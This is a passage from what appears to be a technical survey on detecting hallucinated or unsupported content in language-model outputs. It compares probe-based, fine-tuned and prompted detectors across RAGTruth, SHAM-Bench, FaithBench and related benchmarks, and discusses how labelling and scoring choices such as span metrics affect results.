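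The HalluRAG results are less informative about how well detectors find individual words. Ridder and Schilling (2024), in *The HalluRAG Dataset*, had GPT-4o label whole sentences, and its labels matched human labels on 97.8% of 274 sentences. Furumai and colleagues copied each sentence's label to all its tokens. If one date in a sentence is wrong, every correct word in that sentence also counts as hallucinated, so a detector that flags only the date scores poorly. These labels also favour smoothing because they never change within a sentence, which may be why RAGLens gained much more from smoothing on HalluRAG than on RAGTruth.

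The recency of HalluRAG's questions does suit this kind of test. Ridder and Schilling took them from Wikipedia material newer than February 2024, so the older models that wrote the answers couldn't have learned the facts in training. Qwen3, a 2025 model, may have learned some of them. If so, the source will make less difference to how it processes those facts, as with Bouke's probabilities.

CORTEX's advantage is smaller for whole answers. It scores each answer by its most suspicious token, after lighter smoothing. With Qwen3 on RAGTruth, its average precision was 0.76, against 0.67 for RAGLens, but in the other five combinations of model and dataset it was either behind or less than 0.01 ahead. Matching the other methods is still respectable, since they were trained on labels for whole answers and CORTEX wasn't.

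The comparison includes only methods that read a model's internal states or output probabilities, so it doesn't show whether CORTEX is better than LettuceDetect, which was trained on the same human labels but needs only the text. *SIRIN* (2026) is a toolkit that makes such comparisons easier by running several families of detector through one interface.

### Using a different model from the writer

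CORTEX treats every answer as if it came from a closed model and runs it through a separate open model. The generating model's own hidden states might seem to be better evidence, because they reflect the process that produced any errors.

Gupta and Buscaldi tested this in *External Observers May See More Clearly* (October 2026). They tried to find the first token of each error in answers that Mistral 7B had written for RAGTruth, using either Mistral's own hidden states or those of SmolLM2, a model about a quarter of its size. The table shows the area under the precision–recall curve, which is close to average precision. Guessing would score 0.005. A sequence layer scores whole series of labels, so its effect is similar to smoothing, but it learns from the data.

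| Classifier | Mistral's own states | SmolLM2's states |
|---|---|---|
| Each token separately | 0.172 | 0.130 |
| Recurrent network | 0.205 | 0.193 |
| Recurrent network, sequence layer | 0.172 | 0.227 |
| Recurrent network, attention, sequence layer | 0.221 | 0.242 |
| BERT, sequence layer | 0.043 | 0.079 |

The best result with SmolLM2 is slightly higher than the best with Mistral, but the two simplest classifiers do better with Mistral. The test data contain only 57 errors, and each classifier was trained only once. In a separate check on SmolLM2's own answers, randomly chosen layers did about as well as the carefully selected ones. Gupta and Buscaldi call the evidence preliminary. It suggests that an outside model can detect errors, but it isn't enough to show that an outside model does so better than the one that generated the text.

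*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) found that probes, small classifiers trained on one model's hidden states, could also detect factual errors in text written by other models. Probes on larger models did better regardless of which model had written the text. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026), which also studied factual errors, likewise found that the size of the model reading an answer mattered more than whether that model had written it, although the writer's own states did contain some extra information.

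*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) reports the largest test for faithfulness. An open model processes the source, question and output once. A linear classifier then classifies the whole output using the model's middle-layer hidden states, averaged over the output's tokens. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) had already used a separate model in this way to check news summaries.

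On RAGTruth's test set, the probe's AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.89 with four reading models, compared with 0.86 for the larger LettuceDetect. The probe's advantage was greatest on news summaries, LettuceDetect's weakest task, where the probe scored 0.84 with the best reading model and LettuceDetect scored 0.75. Averaging the two detectors' scores raised the overall AUROC to 0.92. But at the default threshold of 0.5, LettuceDetect had the higher F1, at 0.79 compared with 0.76 for the probe.

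The probe also did much better than asking the same models directly whether the output contained anything unsupported, which gave AUROCs of 0.42 to 0.73. Rathmayr and colleagues tried only one prompt, so a better one might narrow the gap.

They also found that middle layers outperformed the final layer by 0.05 to 0.08 AUROC. CORTEX uses the final layer. Testing it on a middle layer would be worthwhile, although the difference between two hidden states may not behave like a single state.

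### The need for an open model and labelled spans

An organisation that generates answers with a closed model can still check them with CORTEX if it also runs an open model. Processing all 5,934 RAGTruth answers, then training and testing the classifier, took only about 20 minutes on one A100 graphics processor.

The classifier is tied to the model whose hidden states it was trained on, so switching to a newer reader means extracting all the states again and retraining. When Rathmayr and colleagues accidentally used different numerical precisions for training and testing, AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.16. Changing the writer matters less. Leaving one of RAGTruth's six writers out of the training data lowered their probe's AUROC by at most about 0.02, although all six date from 2023.

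Labelled data is harder to obtain than a suitable model. CORTEX's classifier needs answers with the unsupported words marked, and RAGTruth is the only public dataset of retrieval-based answers that Furumai and colleagues considered detailed enough. *RAGognizer* (2026) introduces another dataset with labelled tokens and trains a language model together with its built-in detector, an approach that reduces hallucinations as well as detecting them.

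Manufactured errors are an imperfect substitute for natural ones when training probes. CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023), in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, collected more than 15,000 labelled texts covering news summaries, dialogue replies and restaurant descriptions. Some contained errors that Llama 2 had made naturally, and others contained errors manufactured by editing the text or its source. Probes worked well on the kind of data they were trained on, but poorly when they were trained on manufactured errors and tested on natural ones, or trained on one task and tested on another.

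Labels from one collection may not be enough to train a detector for another, even when the errors are real. Without further training, the probes that Rathmayr and colleagues trained on RAGTruth had AUROCs of only 0.64 to 0.70 on summaries from another benchmark, HaluEval, although RAGTruth also contains summaries. An organisation would probably have to label some of its own outputs before using such a detector on its own documents.

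## Prompted language models and a test of all approaches on the same texts

A general-purpose language model can check an output without training on labelled spans, because a developer can explain the task in plain English. Closed models work too, since the check uses only the text the model returns.

### Getting spans from a prompt

The simplest prompt contains the source, the output and a request for a verdict. Finding the wrong words takes a more specific request, with a reply format that a program can read. The prompt that Huang and Lane used in SHAM-Bench has four parts:

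1. An instruction to find the parts of the answer that state facts the supplied information doesn't support.
2. A reply format: a list of quotations from the answer, each as short as possible, or an empty list if the answer is correct.
3. Four worked examples. In one, a woman called Mara boards a train with a ticket that names no destination, but the answer has her getting off it with a ticket to Copenhagen. The correct list is "got off" and "Copenhagen".
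4. The question, the source and the answer for the model to check.

For the bridge summary, a good reply would list "which opened in 1890", "Saturday" and "£2 million". A program then searches the summary for each quotation and marks every token that overlaps a match. The labels look like LettuceDetect's but have no probabilities, so a user can't adjust a threshold to balance missed errors against false alarms.

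The search fails if the model doesn't quote exactly, for example if it returns "£2m". It can also find too many matches. The word "trains" occurs twice in the bridge summary, so if the model flagged only one of them, a program that marked every match would also mark a correct sentence.

*Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (Semin, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) compares this matching method with tagging, in which the model copies out the whole text and puts tags around the spans, and indexing, in which it gives the spans' numerical positions. Tagging was the most robust across four tasks, while matching was competitive and needed fewer tokens. The paper also introduces LogitMatch, which restricts the model's choices as it writes so that every quotation occurs in the text.

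Tagging can go wrong if the model changes the text while copying it. Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Lie, We Learn*, had GPT-4o tag errors to build a dataset called PsiloQA. They discarded any example that had unpaired tags or whose text, without the tags, differed from the original.

A list of unsupported spans also provides a verdict on the whole output, because any listed span is an error. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) describes a prompt that instructs the model to give a reason and only the first unsupported span, or "none", which is enough for a verdict but not for correcting the text. In *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals*, the model gives a label and the spans separately, so the prompt includes a rule that the list must be empty if the label is "grounded", to keep the two from disagreeing.

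The instructions also have to convey the annotators' conventions. For RAGTruth's business descriptions, Niu and colleagues added a sentence explaining that a blank field means "unknown" rather than "no". A prompted model may not apply this rule unless the instructions state it, whereas LettuceDetect learned it from labelled examples.

### GPT-4-turbo's false alarms

Niu and colleagues tried such prompts on RAGTruth with GPT-4-turbo, then one of the strongest models available. It flagged 60.9% of the text that people had marked as unsupported, but only 18.4% of the text it flagged had been marked. Its F1 was 28.3%, compared with 52.7% for their fine-tuned Llama 2.

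Its verdicts on whole outputs had the same problem. It caught 97.9% of the faulty outputs, but with a precision of 46.9%, which means it flagged about 73% of the test set, although only 35% of the test outputs contain a marked error. The published recall figures imply that the outputs with marked errors are 160 of the 900 answers to questions, 579 of the 900 business descriptions and 204 of the 900 news summaries.

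On business descriptions, GPT-4-turbo had a recall of 100% and a precision of 64.3%. It must have flagged all 900 descriptions, since 579 of them (64.3%) contain unsupported content. Its overall F1 for whole outputs was 63.4%, and a program that flagged all the business descriptions and nothing else would get 62.8%. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) recommends reporting RAGTruth results separately for each task, and these results strongly support that.

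Some of the false alarms were probably real errors that the annotators had missed, but missed errors can't explain why a detector never accepts a business description.

### Seven detectors on the same outputs

Most comparisons between detectors use one dataset, often the one on which some of them were trained. For SHAM-Bench, Huang and Lane combined 6,461 outputs from six human-labelled datasets, covering six tasks. They tested seven detectors:

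- MiniCheck and AlignScore, which judge whole sentences against the source.
- LettuceDetect and a similar token classifier trained on the English part of PsiloQA.
- The Llama 2 model fine-tuned on RAGTruth, and FAVA, another fine-tuned Llama 2, which copies out the text with markers around unsupported content.
- GPT-5-mini with the prompt described above.

The table shows the average F1 over the six tasks. The spread is the standard deviation of the six task scores. For the sentence scores, a sentence counts as hallucinated if it contains any part of a marked span.

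| Detector | Span F1 | Spread | Sentence F1 | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, trained on RAGTruth | 0.518 | 0.19 | 0.638 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5-mini, prompted | 0.498 | 0.07 | 0.691 | 0.07 |
| LettuceDetect | 0.482 | 0.21 | 0.638 | 0.15 |
| FAVA | 0.381 | 0.15 | 0.540 | 0.16 |
| PsiloQA classifier | 0.239 | 0.12 | 0.484 | 0.24 |
| MiniCheck | – | – | 0.632 | 0.12 |
| AlignScore | – | – | 0.595 | 0.16 |

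GPT-5-mini is the best at finding faulty sentences and a close second at finding spans. Its results also vary least between tasks.

The overall span score favours detectors trained on RAGTruth, because RAGTruth supplies a quarter of the summaries and all the data for two of the six tasks, answering questions from passages and describing businesses. Without those two tasks, GPT-5-mini averages 0.46, the Llama 2 model 0.40 and LettuceDetect 0.36. On biographies, GPT-5-mini scores 0.53, the Llama 2 model 0.35 and LettuceDetect 0.20.

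Huang and Lane trace this drop to the error rates in the training data. Errors are rare in RAGTruth's summaries, so the Llama 2 model marks few words even in the XSum summaries collected by Maynez and colleagues, where nearly half the words are unsupported. The PsiloQA classifier marks errors nearly everywhere because 96% of its training examples contain an error.

Detectors also perform worse on unfamiliar formats. AlignScore's sentence F1 falls to 0.29 on business descriptions, probably because its training data contained no database records. MiniCheck reaches 0.49 on the same descriptions, compared with 0.74 on summaries.

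Reasoning step by step before answering affected the prompted models' scores more than any other setting. It raised GPT-5-mini's span F1 from 0.425 to 0.498, with the largest gain on business descriptions, from 0.32 to 0.53. Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, rose from 0.298 to 0.442. Automatically rewriting the prompt to raise its score on a few labelled examples made almost no difference to GPT-5-mini's average. It helped on summaries and hurt on open questions, perhaps because it used only five examples from each test set.

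GPT-5-mini marked at least part of 75% of the spans that humans had marked (7,542 of 10,066). Huang and Lane had GPT-5.4 sort the missed spans, and it attributed 64% of the misses to wrong or doubtful labels. The rest were mostly subtle errors, such as turning a single example into a general rule. Nobody checked this sorting by hand, and a model from the same family as the detector may miss the same errors, so the 64% is weak evidence about the labels.

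### What the test covers

No existing benchmark tests all approaches on the same texts. SHAM-Bench contains no dialogue, and Huang and Lane did not test question-answering metrics or detectors that use internal states.

Some of the six tasks also don't test faithfulness to a source. The models answered open questions and wrote biographies without one, and Huang and Lane later added evidence retrieved by GPT-5, so these tasks are closer to fact-checking. In the translation task, the detectors compare the output with a human translation, which makes it a reference-based test.

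That leaves 5,415 outputs written from a source. About half come from RAGTruth, and most of the rest are XSum summaries by systems that predate large language models. FaithBench is the best test of how a detector handles unfamiliar summaries by language models. It contains 745 summaries that ten models wrote from 75 passages. GPT-5-mini leads there, but with a span F1 of only 0.39, compared with 0.32 for the Llama 2 model and 0.31 for LettuceDetect. For sentences, GPT-5-mini scores 0.49 and MiniCheck 0.38.

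### Credit for flagging nothing

On RAGTruth's news summaries, the Llama 2 model has a span F1 of 0.835 in SHAM-Bench. Niu and colleagues reported 0.388 for their model on the same 900 summaries.

The main reason is a difference in averaging. Niu and colleagues appear to have pooled the text of all the summaries and calculated a single F1, while Huang and Lane calculate an F1 for each output and then take the mean. Huang and Lane don't state how they score an output with no marked errors, but they report that Qwen3-4B with reasoning averages 0.67 on such outputs. An average above zero means that a detector gets credit, presumably the full score of 1, when it correctly flags nothing.

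Suppose a detector flags nothing in ten summaries, two of which contain errors. Its pooled F1 is 0 because it found no errors, but its average F1 per summary is 0.8 because it scores 1 on each of the eight clean summaries.

In RAGTruth's test set, 696 of the 900 summaries are clean, so flagging nothing would score 0.77. The original Llama 2 model's results for whole outputs imply that it correctly left about 633 of them unflagged, which alone adds 0.70 to its average. It also flagged 112 of the 204 faulty summaries. Even if it had marked the spans perfectly in all 112, its average would be 0.83, slightly below the 0.835 in SHAM-Bench. The copy that Huang and Lane tested must therefore have behaved somewhat differently, probably by raising fewer false alarms. But most of the gap between 0.39 and 0.84 comes from the credit for leaving clean summaries unflagged.

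The opposite strategy is to flag every word. If a share $p$ of the words is unsupported, precision is $p$ and recall is 1, so the pooled F1 is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times p \times 1}{p + 1} = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

Flagging everything scores 0.64 when 47% of the words are wrong and 0.06 when 3% are. SHAM-Bench has no pooled scores to compare with these figures, but they are still useful as upper limits, because averaging over outputs can't raise the score above the formula's value at the mean error rate. The table compares both strategies with three detectors.

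| Data | Unsupported words | Flag nothing | Flag every word (at most) | Llama 2 | LettuceDetect | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, answers | 4.1% | 0.82 | 0.08 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| RAGTruth, businesses | 4.0% | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| RAGTruth, news summaries | 3.0% | 0.77 | 0.06 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| XSum summaries | 46.6% | 0.09 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.51 |

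LettuceDetect does worse than flagging nothing on RAGTruth's news summaries and barely better on its answers. GPT-5-mini does much worse on both, because a single false alarm on a clean output loses a full point. As with GPT-4-turbo, some of those alarms may point to real errors that the annotators missed. All three detectors clearly beat both strategies only on the business descriptions.

On XSum, no detector is clearly better than flagging everything. The PsiloQA classifier nearly does this, with a recall of 0.89, and its score of 0.55 is almost the same as LettuceDetect's.

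Huang and Lane found FAVA competitive on RAGTruth, with scores of 0.76 on summaries and 0.70 on answers, and suggest this is because the data resemble its training format. But FAVA would have scored higher on both by flagging nothing, so a simpler explanation is that it rarely flags anything.

The evidence for GPT-5-mini is much stronger on the data where most outputs contain errors. On biographies, the PsiloQA classifier caught 99% of the unsupported words by flagging almost everything, but it scored 0.36, while GPT-5-mini scored 0.53. On Mu-SHROOM, a set of answers to factual questions, GPT-5-mini scored 0.64, while flagging every word would score at most 0.49.

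### Transfer from one dataset to another

PsiloQA did badly in SHAM-Bench, yet Rykov and colleagues found that detectors trained on it outperform those trained on RAGTruth. The contents of the datasets explain how both results can be true.

PsiloQA starts from questions and answers that GPT-4o wrote from Wikipedia passages in 14 languages. Various other models then answered the questions without access to the passages, and made many mistakes. GPT-4o compared each of these answers with the passage and the correct answer, and tagged the differences. The errors are therefore natural, but they come from models answering from memory, whereas RAGTruth's errors come from models that were given the source.

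The GPT-4o labelling cost about $535 for some 70,000 examples, or less than one cent each. Rykov and colleagues estimate that human labels for RAGTruth's 5,934 answers cost roughly $3,000, or about 50 cents each. GPT-4o's labels seem reasonably good. Three people marked 100 of the English answers, and Rykov and colleagues measured agreement by intersection over union (IoU), the amount of text both sides marked divided by the amount either marked. IoU averaged 77% between pairs of people and was 71% between GPT-4o and the people's combined labels.

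Rykov and colleagues then trained the same token classifier, mmBERT, on RAGTruth's answers, on the English part of PsiloQA, and on both. The table shows the IoU of each version on three other datasets. The last column is an estimate of the score for flagging everything, based on the share of unsupported words that Huang and Lane report for their versions of the data.

| Test data | RAGTruth answers | PsiloQA | Both | Flag everything |
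|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAVABench | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| HalluEntity (biographies) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Mu-SHROOM | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.33 |

PsiloQA's advantage is large only on Mu-SHROOM, a similar dataset. Both consist of answers to factual questions, and Rykov and colleagues generated PsiloQA's answers with the same models the Mu-SHROOM organisers had used. PsiloQA also supplied about 23,000 English examples, compared with 5,000 from RAGTruth. On FAVABench, no version of the classifier does noticeably better than flagging everything.

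SHAM-Bench shows the same pattern with the PsiloQA classifier, which beats LettuceDetect on Mu-SHROOM, by 0.56 to 0.46, but scores 0.07 on RAGTruth's answers, about the same as flagging every word. A detector seems to transfer well when the new outputs resemble its training data in both task and error rate, and training on a bigger dataset doesn't remove the need for that resemblance.

### Probes, trained classifiers and prompts

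The *SIRIN* toolkit includes probes on internal states, one of the approaches missing from SHAM-Bench. The probes use the internal states of Qwen3-4B, which is also tested as a prompted judge, with and without fine-tuning. The table reports results for the trained detectors on the same dataset they were trained on.

| Detector | PsiloQA, span F1 | PsiloQA, IoU | RAGTruth answers, AUROC | RAGTruth businesses, AUROC | RAGTruth summaries, AUROC |
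|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best probe | 0.732 | 0.612 | 0.880 | 0.853 | 0.828 |
| ModernBERT classifier | 0.734 | 0.635 | 0.802 | 0.796 | 0.622 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 0.748 | 0.693 | 0.935 | 0.934 | 0.918 |
| Qwen3-4B, prompt only | 0.000 | 0.037 | 0.761 | 0.790 | 0.642 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, prompt only | 0.724 | 0.596 | 0.888 | 0.868 | 0.820 |

The fine-tuned language model has the best result in every column. Its AUROC of 0.918 on news summaries is particularly good, because LettuceDetect missed nearly half of the faulty outputs on that task. GPT-5.4-mini, with no training on either dataset, performs about as well as the best probe on RAGTruth.

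The ModernBERT classifier scored 0.622 on summaries, but such classifiers may be able to do better. Rathmayr and colleagues measured 0.75 for LettuceDetect, which uses the same underlying model.

The working detectors' span F1 scores on PsiloQA, between 0.72 and 0.75, are only slightly higher than the estimated 0.68 from flagging every character. This estimate is based on Qwen3-4B without fine-tuning, which produced no useful tags, so its average precision of 0.513 should equal the share of characters marked as errors. IoU separates the detectors better, and the fine-tuned model has a clear lead on that measure.

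The small prompted model's performance also depended heavily on the reply format. It could judge RAGTruth outputs considerably better than chance but couldn't tag spans, while GPT-5.4-mini could do both.

### Newer judges and their cost

In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6 Sol, a general-purpose OpenAI model, as a judge in October 2026 and compared it with five decision models. Decision models choose between fixed answers and return a probability for each instead of writing text. All six models received the same instructions. The table shows their verdicts on 2,675 RAGTruth outputs, 943 of which contain a marked error. Costs are for the whole set.

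| Judge | Faulty outputs missed | Clean outputs flagged | Balanced accuracy | Cost | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 5.9% | 28.8% | 82.7% | $10.97 | 2.0 |
| Perplexity Decider | 31.5% | 3.2% | 82.7% | $0.09 | 0.3 |
| Jev | 20.6% | 14.4% | 82.5% | $0.22 | 0.3 |
| d1 | 41% | 7% | 75.8% | $0.18 | 0.3 |
| Clef | 60% | 3% | 68.2% | $1.09 | 0.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 2% | 70% | 64.0% | $0.44 | 0.3 |

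GPT-6 Sol is a big improvement on GPT-4-turbo, which flagged about 59% of the clean outputs in the same test set. But GPT-6 Sol is no more accurate on these labels than LettuceDetect, whose published precision and recall correspond to a balanced accuracy of about 84%. At the speed Kovács and Recski report, LettuceDetect would check the whole set on one GPU in at most 90 seconds.

That comparison is probably unfair to GPT-6 Sol, because LettuceDetect may have learned to miss the same errors the annotators missed. GPT-6 Sol flagged roughly 500 outputs that were labeled clean, and these may include many of the errors that Yu and colleagues found when they rechecked the test set. Scoring GPT-6 Sol on the corrected labels would show how many. Liu and colleagues also tried only one prompt, which asked for a verdict without an explanation, so a prompt that allows more reasoning might do better.

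GPT-6 Sol, Perplexity Decider and Jev have nearly the same balanced accuracy but make different mistakes. Perplexity Decider detects 96% of the outputs with three or more marked spans but only 57% of those with one, while GPT-6 Sol detects 91% of those with one. Perplexity Decider, the cheaper model, is therefore weakest on outputs with a single mistake in an otherwise correct text, which are the ones current systems are most likely to produce.

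The best choice also depends on how common errors are. Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are faulty and the rates in the table carry over. GPT-6 Sol would catch 47 of them and raise about 274 false alarms, so a person checking every flag would read about 321 outputs. Perplexity Decider would catch 34 and raise about 30 false alarms, leaving about 64 outputs to read. Running GPT-6 Sol would cost about $4 and Perplexity Decider about 3 cents, both small next to the cost of the reviewer's time.

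Combining cheap judges improves accuracy slightly. Liu and colleagues used Perplexity Decider to judge most outputs and Jev, the second-best decision model, to judge those on which Perplexity Decider was least confident. Balanced accuracy rose to 84.6%, nearly two percentage points above GPT-6 Sol, at little more than 1% of its cost. They chose the share of outputs to send to Jev using the same outputs they tested on, but choosing it on separate data lowered accuracy by at most about half a point.

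GPT-6 Sol's confidence is a less useful guide to whether its verdicts are correct. Across all the kinds of error that Liu and colleagues tested, including factual and logical ones, its stated confidence was at least 90% for 88% of its verdicts, and those verdicts included 69% of its mistakes.

The decision models in this test return only a verdict, so an editor who needs to see which words are wrong would still have to run a span detector on the flagged outputs.

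## What a good score shows about a metric

When GPT-6 Sol correctly flags an error that RAGTruth's annotators missed, the flag counts as a mistake, so GPT-6 Sol's accuracy score may be too low. A score can also make a metric look better than it is, when the metric matches the labels without checking any facts.

### Ratings of whole summaries

Under the strict definition, a single unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. Most benchmarks have one human label per summary and are built on the assumption that annotators applied this rule. *Averaging Bias* tests that assumption.

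The test needs a verdict on each sentence, which the benchmarks lack, so five open language models judged the sentences of about 22,000 summaries. The researchers then took the minimum and the mean of each model's verdicts on a summary. The minimum is 1 only if every sentence passes, as the strict rule requires, and the mean is the share of sentences that pass. The table shows how well each score correlates with the human labels for Qwen3-32B, the most accurate judge.

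| Benchmark | Sentences per summary | Minimum | Mean | Judges for which the mean did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 3.3 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 |
| AggreFact-Other | 2.1 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 5 of 5 |
| DiverSumm | 8.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 |
| HaluEval | 3.6 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 5 of 5 |

The researchers conclude that people tend to pass a summary when most of its sentences are faithful.

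The judges' mistakes could produce the same pattern. One false alarm on a faithful summary drops the minimum from 1 to 0 but lowers the mean only a little. To rule this out, an annotator labelled the sentences of 25 summaries from each benchmark. The judges' error rates ranged from 10% to 29%. The researchers calculate that these rates are too low to explain the results.

That calculation depends on how common errors are. Suppose people apply the strict rule perfectly to eight-sentence summaries, and a judge gets a random 12% of sentences wrong. If 80% of the sentences are faithful, the human labels correlate at 0.47 with the minimum of the judge's sentence scores and 0.43 with their mean. If 90% are faithful, the figures are 0.42 and 0.47, so the mean does better even though people did not average when labelling. A sample of 25 summaries is small for distinguishing between such cases.

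Most of the data comes from HaluEval, which provides little evidence of how human raters judge. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) list its annotator as ChatGPT in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*.

Reading the summaries gives stronger evidence. In AggreFact-Other, which covers sources other than CNN/DailyMail, all five judges flagged at least one sentence in 40% of the summaries labelled faithful. An annotator checked 28 sentences that all five had flagged and found 22 of them unfaithful. If that rate carries over to whole summaries, about 30% of the "faithful" labels in AggreFact-Other are wrong. In AggreFact-CNN, all five judges flagged a sentence in only 2% of the summaries labelled faithful.

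Averaging may not have caused these errors. An annotator who overlooks a false sentence gives the same label as one who notices it but judges it acceptable.

The check also covered only summaries labelled faithful, so it could find only labels that were too lenient. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, reviewed both kinds of label and found that most of the wrong ones were too strict. They took 1,749 examples from 14 datasets, had four language models judge them, and reviewed 344 cases in which a model had argued well against the label. They judged 117 of the labels wrong and 159 examples ambiguous. Their AggreFact-CNN sample started with 47 supported and 47 unsupported summaries and ended with 62 and 21, so at least 15 of the "unsupported" labels changed to "supported".

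These corrections changed the ranking of detectors. MiniCheck fell from second to fifth of nine, while OpenAI's o1 rose from third to second. The procedure probably favoured o1, though, because it corrected a label only if a general-purpose language model had given a different one, and such models tend to give similar labels. Seo and colleagues left the four models used to select the cases out of the ranking, but kept closely related models in it.

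Labels that are too lenient also distort the design of metrics. Suppose people pass a three-sentence summary that contains one false sentence. A checker that uses the lowest sentence score will reject it, which the benchmark will count as a mistake. A checker that averages will give it about 0.67 and may pass it. If developers use agreement with such labels to set a threshold, or to choose between the mean and the minimum for CTC, they will tend to pick the more lenient option. *Averaging Bias* warns of this effect and a similar one on models trained with the labels, but doesn't measure either.

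### Statements that need outside knowledge

Careful annotators can also disagree about the same sentence. *SemEval-2024 Shared Task 6* (2024) collected five yes-or-no verdicts on each output and reports that the annotators often didn't agree on what counted as a hallucination.

Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, tried to record such disagreement. Their annotators marked spans in 660 summaries by ten language models and chose among three labels:

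- **Benign:** clearly a hallucination, but one that world knowledge, common sense or logical reasoning supports, so a reader would accept it. The bridge's opening date is an example.
- **Questionable:** people may disagree about whether it is a hallucination.
- **Unwanted:** clearly a hallucination, and not benign.

Annotators' agreement on telling unwanted hallucinations from faithful text was 0.75, on a scale where 1 is perfect. It fell to 0.58 when questionable cases formed a third class and benign ones counted as faithful. The annotators reached these levels only after discussing their differences. In the first round, agreement was sometimes as low as 0.

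The choice of which labels count as errors changes the ranking of the summarisers. GPT-4o did best if only unwanted hallucinations count, with at least one in 39% of its summaries. GPT-3.5 Turbo did best if all three kinds count, at 62%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from fourth place, at 49%, to joint seventh, at 84%, because many of its additions were benign. (The rates are high because Bao and colleagues deliberately chose difficult summaries.)

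The same choice affects detectors' scores. Bao and colleagues counted benign hallucinations as acceptable when they tested 12 detectors, so a detector that flagged "1890" would score lower for following the strict definition. None of the 12 had a balanced accuracy above 58%.

The selection of summaries also lowered these scores. Bao and colleagues chose summaries on which five popular detectors disagreed, so at least one detector was wrong about each summary. But three versions of MiniCheck, which was not used in the selection, scored only 50% to 55%, so the summaries seem hard to judge. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) later reported 71.9% for a small Qwen model with a prompting method called FaithJudge.

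Ding and colleagues consider the labels "benign" and "questionable" too vague to apply consistently. In one of their examples, an article reports that a day of golf equalled a record with five holes-in-one. The summary wrongly credits the record to Camilo Villegas for making two of them. One FaithBench annotator called this error benign and two called it questionable.

Their replacement is a class called "Out-Dependent", for sentences that don't follow from the document alone but do follow from the document together with outside knowledge. If $D$ is the document, $E$ is knowledge of the world and $s$ is the sentence, the condition is

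$$D \nvDash s \quad\text{and}\quad (E \cup D) \vDash s$$

where $\vDash$ means "entails". For example, the golf article says that Jack Nicklaus has collected six green jackets, and a summary says he has won the Masters six times. A golf fan sees a paraphrase, because the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket. Someone who doesn't follow golf sees an unsupported claim.

Annotators had to cite a reliable web page for every sentence they put in this class, which makes the label easier to check than "benign". In 2,044 sentences from summaries by GPT-5 and other models, they found these proportions:

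| Class | Share of sentences |
|---|---|
| Stated in the document | 61% |
| Inferred from the document alone | 13% |
| Dependent on outside knowledge | 9% |
| Unfaithful | 15% |

The boundary therefore matters a great deal. Counting the outside-knowledge sentences as errors would raise the error rate from 15% to about 24%.

The new class still combines two kinds of content. The Masters sentence uses outside knowledge to interpret something in the article, while "which opened in 1890" adds a fact that isn't in the bridge article. Both meet the formal condition, but an editor might want to flag only the date.

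Ding and colleagues excluded the outside-knowledge sentences when they calculated the detectors' accuracy. The best detector, GPT-5 with access to the annotators' web pages, had a balanced accuracy of 83.6% on the clearer cases that remained. When the researchers prompted language models to identify the outside-knowledge sentences, the models usually labeled them faithful.

### Where an error begins and ends

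Two people can agree that a sentence contains an error and still mark different words. These differences can be studied in Mu-SHROOM, which covers 14 languages and keeps each annotator's spans. Belikova and Rykov analysed its 154 English answers, each annotated by about 11 people. They compared 6,280 pairs of annotations in which two people had marked different text in the same answer. In 22.3% of these pairs, one person's spans lay inside the other's, as with "£2 million" and "will cost £2 million".

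Metrics for spans treat such differences in different ways:

- **Exact-span F1** accepts a predicted span only if it starts and ends at the same characters as a reference span.
- **Character F1** ignores the boundaries and compares which characters the detector and the annotators marked. Intersection over union (IoU) uses the same overlap but gives lower scores.
- **Span Coverage F1**, which Belikova and Rykov propose, accepts a predicted span if it lies entirely inside a reference span.

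For Span Coverage F1, precision and recall are

$$P_{\text{cov}} = \frac{\text{predicted spans that lie inside a reference span}}{\text{all predicted spans}}$$

$$R_{\text{cov}} = \frac{\text{reference spans that contain a predicted span}}{\text{all reference spans}}$$

and the score is their harmonic mean.

Suppose that in the sentence "The Forth Bridge, which opened in 1890, will close to trains on Saturday", the annotator marked "which opened in 1890" and "Saturday", 28 characters in all. The table gives the scores for three possible predictions.

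| Predicted spans | Exact-span F1 | Character F1 | Character IoU | Span Coverage F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1890" and "on Saturday" | 0 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| "1890" and "Saturday" | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 1 |
| "1" and "S" | 0 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 1 |

In the top row, the detector marked 15 characters, 12 of which are among the 28 the annotator marked. Character F1 is therefore 2 × 12 / (15 + 28), or 0.56. Span Coverage F1 counts "1890" as correct but not "on Saturday", because the annotator did not mark "on". This score would double if the detector had left out that word.

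The bottom row shows the new metric's weakness. A detector that flags a single character of each error gets a perfect score, although it would be useless to an editor. Belikova and Rykov confirmed this on Mu-SHROOM, where such predictions covered 3.1% of the marked text but had a Span Coverage F1 of 1. They recommend reporting the metric alongside one that measures overlap.

They also scored the annotators. For each answer, they treated one annotator's spans as the prediction and built the reference from the other annotators' spans. The reference contained either the characters that most of the others had marked or those that at least one of them had marked.

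| Metric | Marked by most others | Marked by any other |
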